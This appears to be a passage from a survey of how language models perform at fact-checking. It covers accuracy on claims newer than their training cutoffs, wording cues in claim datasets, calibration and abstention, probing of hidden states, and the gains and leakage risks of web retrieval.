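Tests outside politics have also found no drop. In *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), models judged whether claims from materials-science papers were feasible, and did almost equally well on papers from before and after their cutoffs. *Test of Time* (2025) reports no decline for eight models on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months. These results are weak evidence about news, because a model can often work out the answers to science questions from established science but can't work out how a senator voted last week.

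### What the wording gives away

Cues in a claim's wording are still available after a model's training cutoff, so they could also help keep scores from dropping on newer claims. Researchers measure these cues with claim-only tests. They train a classifier on claims and their labels, without any evidence, and see how far it beats the simplest baseline on unseen claims.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019). They used FEVER, a large dataset of claims that paid annotators wrote from Wikipedia. Without the evidence, a classifier built on BERT, an early Google language model, got 61.7% of the labels right, against a baseline of 33.3%. That was within eight percentage points of a leading system that used the evidence. The annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones. In the training data, 83% of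 the uses of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to" were in claims labelled "refuted".

BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, so it might have known some of the answers. To separate the effects of knowledge and wording, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice. It scored 57.3% when it started with word representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some information about the world, and 54.1% when it started with random ones. Most of its advantage over the 33.3% baseline therefore came from patterns in the claims.

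The researchers then built a test in which a claim's wording alone couldn't reveal its label. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair with a contrary fact but the same label. For example, they matched "Tim Roth is an English actor" with a claim that he is American, and made up evidence to support it. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs turns both supported claims into refuted ones, so every claim appears once with each label. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, where guessing would score 50%.

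Real political claims have weaker cues than this. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) trained classifiers on 13,581 PolitiFact claims. Given only the claim, BERT chose the correct label out of six 27.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for always choosing the most common label. The cues also seem partly specific to each fact-checker. On Snopes claims, a claim-only BERT had a macro F1 of 0.31 when trained on Snopes and 0.27 when trained on PolitiFact. Search results also contained cues, and BERT scored higher on PolitiFact when given only the search snippets (35.1%) than when given only the claim.

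Careful writing can remove most of the cues in a claim's wording that hint at its verdict. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset built from Wikipedia, a classifier that saw only the claim reached 58%, against a baseline of 56%.

Pelrine and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with RoBERTa is the clearest evidence that wording matters on PolitiFact. GPT-4's macro F1 was 0.74 on claims that a reader could judge and 0.59 on claims that three annotators had marked as impossible to assess, a drop that would be expected if the model relies on knowledge. RoBERTa's rose from 0.57 to 0.72, even though it had learned from fact-checks published years earlier, so it must have been picking up on style. On the older LIAR set, RoBERTa scored 64.7% and GPT-4 66.5%, so a score in the mid-sixties there doesn't prove that a model knows any politics.

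### Newer models on claims from 2025 and 2026

A test set of recent claims goes out of date as soon as companies train new models. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) therefore add 1,000 claims to *VERITAS* every quarter, and have promised to continue until at least the end of 2028. The set now has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, dating from the start of 2020 to March 2026, and many include images or video.

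The process is automatic. Software collects new fact-checks from accredited organisations and looks for the original posts. Language models rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone and doesn't reveal the verdict. Four models then convert the fact-checker's verdict into a score from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (acceptable as it stands). Very few fact-checks end in a positive verdict, so the models also write corrected versions of false claims until half the claims for each quarter are true. In a sample of 204 claims, 97.5% of the scores fell in the same third of the scale as human annotators' judgements.

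The main measure is mean squared error. A perfect model scores 0, a model that always answers "not enough information" scores about 1, and a completely reversed verdict gives a squared error of 4 on that claim. When the models worked from memory, their average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before their cutoffs to more than 0.8 on later claims. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The next table compares a sample from the whole period with the first quarter of 2026, which is later than every model's cutoff. Accuracy is the share of claims that a model assigned to the correct category out of three.

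| Model, without search | Accuracy, 2020 to 2026 | Accuracy, early 2026 | Error, 2020 to 2026 | Error, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 81% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 81% | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 82% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 74% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 45% | 0.57 | 0.83 |
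| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 44% | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 42% | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Every model was less accurate on the newest claims, by 5 to 19 points. Some of this drop may have occurred because an improved download tool brought in more images and videos in early 2026, and most models do worse on video claims. But Rothermel and colleagues found the same rise in error for text-only claims after the cutoff.

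On the early 2026 claims, all eight models had larger errors on true claims than on false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 1.21 on true claims and 0.05 on false ones. A model with no knowledge of an event seems inclined to label a true report of it false. This tendency lowers accuracy a lot on a balanced test but very little on a test of mostly false claims like LIAR-New, where accuracy can hardly reveal a loss of knowledge.

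That can't be the whole reason GPT-4's accuracy held up in 2022, since it seems to have dropped little on the true claims either. It may have fallen less because it was lower to begin with. GPT-4 got about 75% of a balanced PolitiFact sample right from memory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% on VERITAS. The two tests are too different for this to be more than a guess.

VERITAS also provides some evidence on whether models remember facts or only verdicts. Nearly all of its true claims are corrected versions of false ones, so a model that had only learned to associate a topic with "false" would reject them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on an evenly split sample, which means it accepted at least 80% of the true claims, even if it made no mistakes on the false ones. Stylistic giveaways in the corrected claims are unlikely to explain this, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both recognised true claims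 slightly more often in their original form than in corrected form. So Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned more than the verdicts, though it could have learned the facts from either the news or the fact-checks.

A claim can also be newer than a model while the facts behind it are old. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 901 English claims from fact-checks published between October and December 2025. Each model wrote a fact-check of each claim from memory, and the researchers compared its evidence with the evidence in the published article. The two matched closely for 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model.

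One of these claims was that Ronald Reagan signed the law requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status, which he did in 1986. Another was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which Scarborough did in 2022. A third, that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, was new, but a model could doubt it from two older facts: he was born in 2006, and senators must be at least 30.

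He and colleagues call all such claims potentially contaminated because they want to know whether a test forces a system to search for evidence. A claim can be flagged because the model knows the underlying facts or because it has read the published verdict, and the results suggest that knowing the facts is the main reason. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, two years before the claims, so it can't have read the fact-checks. Yet 23% of the claims were flagged for it, compared with 17% for GPT-5.2, whose data runs to August 2025.

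With web search on, the models were 5 to 11 points more accurate on the flagged claims than on the rest, and their macro F1 was 2 to 11 points higher. The differences were statistically significant for four of the six models. Prior knowledge may have helped the models search, or the flagged claims may just have been easier, since well-documented facts are easier to find.

Dating a claim by the event rather than by the fact-check avoids part of the problem. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) treats a claim as new only if the event happened after the model's cutoff, and keeps only claims that are new to every model in the study, so it would exclude the Scarborough walrus claim.

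### When remembering an old verdict is useful

Quelle and Bovet argue that memory of past fact-checks may be a benefit rather than a flaw, because the same false claims recur on other platforms and in other languages. This is a good argument for some uses. A platform labeling old hoaxes that resurface doesn't need a model that can investigate claims, and neither does someone asking a chatbot about a chain message that has circulated for years. For these uses, accuracy on old claims is roughly the right measure.

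DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that most of the claims they tested were older than their evaluation and that models may do worse on emerging ones. If He and colleagues' estimates are about right, models' existing knowledge covers fewer than a third of the claims that fact-checkers took up in late 2025. That share includes both repeated claims and new claims about old facts.

A remembered verdict can also go out of date. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until she won it in July 2019. Likewise, if Congress did vote its members the rumoured 21% pay raise, a model that remembered only PolitiFact's 2022 verdict would still label the claim false.

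## Confidence and declining to answer

A model that knows nothing useful about a claim can guess or decline to give a verdict. Most accuracy scores don't capture this choice, either because the test forces a verdict or because it counts "not enough information" as a miss, as DeVerna and colleagues' study did. But for someone who acts on the answer, a wrong verdict is usually worse than no verdict.

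### Coverage, accuracy and calibration

Coverage is the share of claims on which a model commits to a verdict. If a model answers 60 out of 100 claims and gets 48 right, its coverage is 60%. Its accuracy is 80% (48 / 60) on the claims it answered and 48% on all the claims, and a company could truthfully advertise either accuracy figure.

Some studies also report the share of claims on which the model either answered correctly or declined to answer. In this example, that is (48 + 40) / 100, or 88%. A model that never answered would score 100%, so this measure means little unless coverage is also reported.

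Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model reports 80% confidence on each of 50 claims, it should be right about roughly 40 of them. If it is right about only 30, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers often group answers into bands by confidence and average the size of the gap across bands, weighting each band by its number of answers, to get the expected calibration error. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to trust.

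### Model size and caution

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The models had no access to search, and fact-checkers had rated each claim plainly true or false. Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users by asking questions such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language. Annotators sorted the replies into "true", "false" and "other".

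When GPT-4o gave a verdict, it was right up to 89% of the time, but it gave verdicts on fewer than 40% of the claims. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, gave verdicts on up to 88% of the claims and was right about 60% of the time. Always answering "false" would have been right for 59% of the full set. If each model's two figures come from the same prompt, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict on about 4% of all claims and Llama 2 7B on about 35%.

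Qazi and colleagues treat coverage as a measure of confidence and compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate their ability and more competent people underrate theirs. I think the comparison goes too far. Coverage measures how definite a reply sounds. The annotators labeled "probably", "misleading" and "partially true" as "other", so GPT-4o's replies may have leaned toward the correct verdict on many claims counted as unanswered. Declining to judge a claim also doesn't show that a model underrates its ability if its answer would have been little better than a guess.

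It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from size. The smallest models in the study were Meta's and Mistral's, while most of the large ones were OpenAI's, and OpenAI may simply have trained its models to hedge more. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* has a cleaner comparison, because its authors ran two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same 61,514 claims and let them answer "no verdict". The accuracies they report must refer to answered claims, since GPT-4o can't have got 73% of all claims right while declining 43% of them. The last two columns follow from the first two:

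| Model | Coverage | Accuracy on answered claims | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 73% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 69% | 58% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 64% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 55% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 53% | 34% | 30% |

GPT-4o ranks first on answered claims but third on all claims. The larger Llama declined more than twice as often as the smaller one but was less accurate when it answered. So a larger model isn't always better at choosing which claims to decline, and declining more often doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts on the rest.

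A model can be accurate and still give a verdict on most claims. In Qazi and colleagues' test, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview gave a verdict on 72% of the claims and was right on 84% of those. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from GPT-4o's on the claims that both models answered, but o1-preview cost about 40 times as much to run as GPT-4o.

Instructions to be careful can also have the opposite effect. The fourth prompt told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and to answer "true" or "false" only when "absolutely certain". The smaller models gave more verdicts with this prompt than with the casual questions, perhaps because it also required a structured answer.

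The most worrying result is for new claims, which a cautious model should decline to judge more often. Qazi and colleagues used the fact-checker prompt on 2,112 claims from after every model's training cutoff. The larger models gave wrong verdicts on a bigger share of the full set than they did with older claims, so any extra caution didn't make up for their missing knowledge.

### Asking a model how sure it is

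Confidence is useful for deciding which verdicts to trust only if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure of this is ROC-AUC. For claims, it is the chance, as a percentage, that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

Suppose two false claims get doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones get 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one false and one true claim, three are in the right order and one isn't (0.4 against 0.5), so the ROC-AUC is 75. Halving every score would leave it at 75, so ROC-AUC doesn't measure calibration. It also doesn't set the coverage, so someone still has to choose the doubt score above which the model declines to answer.

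On hard questions, a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent models on medical questions, 200 from each of three sets. On the specialist set, the models answered between 30% and 58% correctly, and the ROC-AUC of their stated confidence ranged from 41 to 61. Only Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus scored above 55. It scored 87 on one of the easier sets, but it answered 94.5% of those questions correctly, so there were far fewer wrong answers to flag.

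These were exam-style questions, but there is similar evidence from public claims. In August 2026 the fact-checking company Lenz reported that five leading models expressed high confidence in the great majority of their verdicts but often disagreed with one another. Confidence was more useful when pooled, because the models agreed far more often when all of them were confident than when at least one wasn't. However, agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake.

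Other signals may work better than asking a model how confident it is. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning. On three fact-checking datasets, this combination had a lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence. The system used it to decide whether to answer immediately or search first.

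### Reading a model's internal states

A more ambitious idea is to examine the numbers inside the model instead of its answer. Earlier researchers had found signs that a model can encode a correct answer internally while writing a wrong one. If that is common, those numbers might contain information about a claim that is missing from the model's verdict.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 fact-checking methods on nine datasets, using three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. Some methods use the probability the model assigns to the claim's wording. Others, including the paper's own method, INTRA, use the model's internal activity.

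A language model splits a claim into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. INTRA turns these hidden states into a single score in three steps.

It begins by merging the tokens' hidden states at each layer into one. Write hᵢ for the hidden state of token i. A learned vector θ determines how much weight each token gets:

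aᵢ = exp(θ · hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θ · hₖ)

h = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

The weights add up to 1, so h is a weighted average in which informative tokens can count for more than words like "the".

Next, a simple classifier with learned weights W converts that average into a probability that the claim is true:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−W · h))

This gives one probability per layer. Finally, INTRA combines the layers:

score = b + Σₗ βₗ q(pₗ)

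Here pₗ is the probability from layer l, and q puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale, since a probability of 0.7 from one layer may correspond to 0.9 from another. The learned numbers βₗ and b set how much each layer contributes. The sum covers only the middle third of the model (layers 11 to 22 in Llama) because the earliest and latest layers were less informative. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted θ and W on one part of the training data and βₗ and b on another.

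For comparison, they also had each model judge the claims in words, with and without snippets from Google, and had the much larger GPT-4.1 judge them without search. The next table gives ROC-AUC. The last two columns show Llama's results on the two datasets of fact-checked claims, with GPT-4.1 alongside:

| Method | Average, nine datasets | AVeriTeC | X-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated judgement | 72.0 | 62.9 | 51.9 |
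| Stated judgement with search snippets | 77.5 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| INTRA | 73.3 | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4.1, stated judgement | 84.0 | 76.7 | 62.8 |

INTRA has the best average of the search-free methods on the small models, but its lead over asking the model directly is 1.3 points. For Llama alone it reaches 77.7, level with search. That tie depends heavily on several datasets of simple statements that people would not need to fact-check, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". INTRA scores 99 on the dataset about cities. On fact-checked claims, search beats INTRA by 8 points on AVeriTeC and by 16 on X-Fact, which covers 25 languages. Some of that lead may come from Google returning the published fact-checks.

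Even the 1.3 points are doubtful evidence of hidden knowledge. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on part of PopQA, a set of claims about well-known and obscure subjects, and included the rest in the nine-dataset average. The two parts share no subjects or question templates, but they contain the same kind of claim. Without PopQA, the published scores average 71.7 for INTRA and 72.6 for the stated judgement. INTRA stays ahead for Llama but falls behind for the other two models.

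The comparison may also favor INTRA over the model's stated verdict. The published prompt asks for a short explanation and then "TRUE" or "FALSE". If the score depends only on that last word, all the claims a model calls false tie, while INTRA can rank them. Some of INTRA's advantage for Llama could then come from doubt that the model would have expressed if asked for a percentage.

On PopQA itself, INTRA scores 89.3 for Llama, far above the 72.8 for the model's stated judgement. This shows that Llama's internal states contain information missing from its verdicts. But the false claims in PopQA are wrong answers that Llama had given, and it presumably made more mistakes about obscure subjects. INTRA could therefore do well by detecting that a subject is unfamiliar, even if those states held no trace of the correct answer. Detecting unfamiliarity would still be useful for deciding whether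 to search.

When asked to judge non-English claims in words, the models refused or did something similar in up to 58% of cases. INTRA always produces a score, but its ROC-AUC on X-Fact was only 57 to 59 across the three models. For the most part, the refusals therefore don't seem to have hidden much knowledge. INTRA's practical appeal is its speed. It takes about 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.25 for a stated judgement and 0.95 with search.

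### Why search can produce more wrong verdicts

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, show what happens to a cautious model when it gets search results. They had GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, write news stories with deliberate errors, such as a tennis final on the wrong date, and split the stories into single claims by hand. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with up to five Google results for each:

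| GPT-4o's verdict | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 349 (50%) | 493 (71%) |
| Wrong | 33 (5%) | 92 (13%) |
| None | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |
| Accuracy on answered claims | 91% | 84% |

From memory, GPT-4o mostly gave verdicts on claims it had some information about and declined the rest. With search, it gave 203 more verdicts, a net increase of 144 right and 59 wrong. This means 71% of the added verdicts were right, well below the 91% it got right from memory. Right and wrong verdicts can both increase because the model declines fewer claims.

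Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 errors to irrelevant search results and 27 to bad reasoning. The other 10 occurred when Google returned no results. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims without results and got 64 of them right. Yao and colleagues suspect that it treated the missing evidence as a sign that the claim was false.

That guess works well when most claims are false, as 76% were here. Search raised the share of false claims that GPT-4o judged correctly from 39% to 72%. For true claims, the share judged correctly fell from 87% to 68%, and the share judged wrongly rose from 2% to 15%. If half the claims had been true, search would have raised correct verdicts by about 7 percentage points and wrong ones by about 10.

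On Yao and colleagues' claims in their original form, search produced 144 more right verdicts and 59 more wrong ones, so it was the better choice unless a wrong verdict does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. That might well be true for a newsroom tool that passes unanswered claims to a reporter. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer one may be better at ignoring irrelevant results, but the same calculation applies to any system that answers more claims when it can search.

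### How often current models guess

Companies have had a reason to build models that guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that a test encourages models to attempt every question if it rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones. Its own test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores refusals as zero. It uses factual questions from fields such as law, health and business, not fact-checked claims.

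Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. In October 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the firm's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

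A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. If a is the share of questions a model gets right and r its hallucination rate, it gets r(1 − a) of all questions wrong, and its net score is:

a − r(1 − a)

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 54, and Opus 5.5's was 48. That works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong for Carbon, and about 65% right and 17% wrong for Opus 5.5. Although Opus 5.5 got more answers right, Carbon was much better at declining to answer when it would otherwise have been wrong.

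These rates don't carry over directly to fact-checking. A guess at an open question is nearly always wrong, but a guess at whether a claim is true has at least an even chance of being right on a balanced set. The chance is better on a set of mostly false claims if the model has learned that most checked claims are false. If a model guesses whenever it is unsure, its score on a typical fact-checking test will therefore overstate what it has learned.

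## What retrieved evidence adds to accuracy

DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT-4o, using PolitiFact's six labels, scored a macro F1 of 0.26 from memory, 0.76 with web search and 0.90 with summaries of PolitiFact's own articles in the prompt. Much of the gain probably comes from reading a verdict that a fact-checker had already published. When models have to work out the verdict from other evidence, their macro F1 on PolitiFact claims rises by only about 0.03 to 0.11.

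### How a retrieval system checks one claim

*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete run of its system on one claim, that comparing oil and gas prices in June 2008 and March 2022 shows oil companies are price gouging.

The system's main model had no internet access, but it could call a separate search tool up to ten times. It first broke the claim into facts it could look up, which it hadn't been instructed to do, and then searched for the price of oil in June 2008. The search tool received only this query, not the claim.

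Next, the tool fetched pages and ranked them. Tian and colleagues tried a commercial search service from the company Cohere and the top ten results from DuckDuckGo, so in both cases an outside search engine chose the order. A system that searches its own collection has to do the ranking itself. DeVerna and colleagues' system turned every article summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then did the same for the speaker and the claim, and compared the two lists:

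similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the list for the claim and d is the list for a summary. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The prompt included the summaries most similar to the claim.

Then the search tool cut the pages down to the relevant passages. For the oil claim, it returned a short summary that put the June 2008 price at about $132 to $140 a barrel. The main model then searched for March 2022 and got prices of about $100 to $116. At this step, ClaimCheck, the system that Putta and colleagues built, uses a model to summarise each page in at most five sentences, or discard the page if nothing in it is relevant to the claim.

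Finally, the main model compared the evidence with the claim. It attributed the high prices on both dates to geopolitical events, found no direct evidence of price gouging, and rated the claim "false".

The reasoning sounds sensible but has two problems. The model never looked up the price of gasoline, even though the claim's argument depends on whether gasoline had become expensive relative to oil. It also blamed geopolitics for the 2008 price, which nothing in the search results supported. A verdict can match the fact-checkers' even when the evidence behind it doesn't settle the question.

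Newer systems try to catch such gaps. After ClaimCheck combines its summaries, its model decides whether something is missing and can search again. *OpenFC* (2026) requires its model to search before it judges, and sets a cutoff date for evidence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives a model written guides to professional practice, which cover how to split up a claim, when to stop searching and how to look for evidence against a first impression.

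### Independent evidence and published verdicts

A model judging the congressional pay-raise rumour from independent evidence, such as the salary history and the spending bill, would have to work out what the bill changed, decide how much that matters, and choose a label. PolitiFact's article already contains this analysis and the verdict, so a model that finds it only has to recognise that it covers the same claim. A fact-check with its verdict sentences removed falls between the two, since a reporter has already picked out the relevant facts.

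To keep published verdicts out of the results, researchers filter pages by date or by site. Neither filter is watertight.

A date filter drops pages newer than the claim, or newer than its fact-check. *PASS-FC* (2025), another search-based system, relies mainly on such a filter to block the official fact-checks. The filter should remove the article about the claim in question, but it will let through an older fact-check of the same rumour. An early version of ClaimCheck, from May 2025, gives an idea of how often this happens, because it was designed to search for fact-checks older than each claim. Putta and colleagues report that it found a usable one for 15.8% of the 500 AVeriTeC claims they tested.

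It is also hard to tell when a web page was published. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) examined the evidence annotators attached to AVeriTeC's claims. Of the 2,232 pieces with a trustworthy date on the page, 419 (18.8%) were newer than the claim.

A filter that blocks known fact-checking sites still lets in other reports published after the claim. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any search result with words such as "debunk", but did not limit results by date. One of the claims it tested came from a June 2017 *New York Times* editorial about Sarah Palin. The search results included an August 2017 report that the *Times* had corrected the editorial, which reveals the answer almost as clearly as a fact-check would.

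The safest approach is to filter search results by both source and date. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) blocks more than 150 fact-checking domains and limits the search to pages published before the claim.

### The 20-point gain from search agents

Tian and colleagues tested their system on a sample of LIAR-New, counting "half true" claims as true. Their main result is that search raised macro F1 by up to 20 points. The 20-point gain came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which went from 0.478 to 0.683.

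To save money, the researchers ran this model on only 100 claims, of which 11 were true. The F1 scores they published for each label are enough to work out how many claims it got right:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| True claims judged correctly | 0 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| False claims judged correctly | 87 of 89 | 81 of 89 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 88% |

These counts probably combine the five runs of each test, so they don't reproduce the averaged macro F1 exactly. Accuracy hardly changed with search. GPT-4 called almost everything false without search, but with it recognised most of the true claims and accepted a few more false ones. That is a real improvement, but its size depends on seven claims, and the margin of error on the score with search was 0.145.

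Tian and colleagues' test of a later GPT-4, from January 2024, gives a better estimate because it covered 588 claims. With retrieved evidence, the model's macro F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Here too the gain was almost entirely on true claims, where F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.52. Claude 3 Haiku gained 0.07, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral gained between 0.05 and 0.06, and Vicuna, the weakest at writing queries, lost 0.01.

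These gains include the effect of published verdicts. PolitiFact was the most common source, and in GPT-4's searches it appeared more often than the next nine sites combined. Tian and colleagues therefore repeated the test using DuckDuckGo with PolitiFact blocked. The January 2024 GPT-4 scored 0.67, compared with 0.70 when PolitiFact was available and 0.59 without search. Blocking PolitiFact thus left a gain of 0.08, about 70% of the original. But two other fact-checkers, Snopes and Check Your Fact, were not blocked, and both were among the ten most common sources in the main test, so the gain from independent evidence alone may be smaller.

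Another of the paper's results is consistent with this. Search made no difference on claims that a reader could judge from their text, and the improvement came from claims with missing context, such as those that refer to an unnamed document. If search had mainly supplied independent facts, it would probably have helped with clear claims too. A fact-check is especially useful for a vague claim because it repeats the claim's wording and explains what it refers to. However, GPT-4 may already have had more information about the clear claims, which would also explain the result.

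Search also added almost nothing on several older test sets. On FEVER-v2, a harder version of FEVER, GPT-4 scored 0.85 with or without search, presumably because it had learned most of Wikipedia in training. On X-Fact it scored 0.57 both ways, which left plenty of room for improvement, but when given the search tool it made fewer than one search for every two claims.

### ClaimCheck and the 52% baseline

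ClaimCheck reached 76.4% accuracy on 500 AVeriTeC claims with Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a gaming PC. Putta and colleagues report 52.0% for the same model without evidence, which suggests search added about 24 points.

The comparison may not be fair. Putta and colleagues write that they took the no-evidence scores from their own May 2025 paper. That paper contains the scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but its only Qwen model is the older Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 26.0%. So it's unclear where the 52.0% came from, or whether the model was allowed to reason at length before answering, as it was in ClaimCheck.

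ClaimCheck's final prompt instructs the model to label a claim "refuted" if it has no credible support, and to use "not enough information" only as a last resort. This suits AVeriTeC, where 61% of the claims are refuted and only 7% lack enough evidence. Unless the no-evidence run used the same instructions, some of the 24-point gain comes from better guidance on the labels. A more cautious baseline is the 61% that a program would get by always answering "refuted", which ClaimCheck beats by 15 points.

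ClaimCheck filtered pages by date, but Putta and colleagues don't describe blocking fact-checking sites. Older fact-checks of recurring rumours could therefore still have appeared, as they did for about one claim in six in the May version.

Access to the fact-checks behind AVeriTeC's labels may not have affected the score much. GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search had no date limit and often found those fact-checks, yet it scored 74.6%, no better than ClaimCheck. Putta and colleagues suspect that the labels cap accuracy at around 80%. AVeriTeC labels the claim that Joe Biden wants to ban fracking "refuted", but labels the claim that he said he wants to ban it "conflicting evidence". Even someone with all the evidence might not be able to tell which claim gets which label.

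### Gains with stricter filters

Sahitaj and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 17,856 PolitiFact claims by public figures. They used each claim as a search query and put the ten short extracts from the results page in the prompt. They excluded fact-checking sites, so their results better show what independent evidence adds, at least with a very simple search.

In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) started from PolitiFact's articles and had annotators delete every sentence that gave away the verdict or commented on the facts. Their system, RAV, generates a series of questions about the claim, answers them from the remaining text and then picks a label. In one version, the model answered the questions from memory instead.

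The table sets these results beside Tian and colleagues' test with PolitiFact blocked. All the scores are macro F1 on PolitiFact claims:

| Study | Model | Labels | No evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4 (January 2024) | 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Sahitaj and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Sahitaj and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Shukla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

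The gains are all modest, and the largest comes from the best evidence. Shukla and colleagues' articles contained the facts a professional had gathered for each claim, while Sahitaj and colleagues' model received only snippets of search results. Their smaller Llama models gained about as much as the large one. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may write better queries and make better use of the results.

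### Web search and curated summaries in DeVerna and colleagues' study

DeVerna and colleagues compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims with all six labels. The table gives macro F1 for eight of the models or pairs of models. OpenAI's search versions are separate models from the standard ones, but appear here in the same row:

| Model | Memory | Web search | Six summaries | Search and summaries |
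|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Reasoning helped only a little when models checked claims from memory. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but both Gemini models did slightly worse with it.

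DeVerna and colleagues think the Gemini models had trouble finding useful sources. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version in none. A missing link doesn't prove that a model found nothing, but the scores are also what one would expect if the models got little from search. These models date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about Google's current ones.

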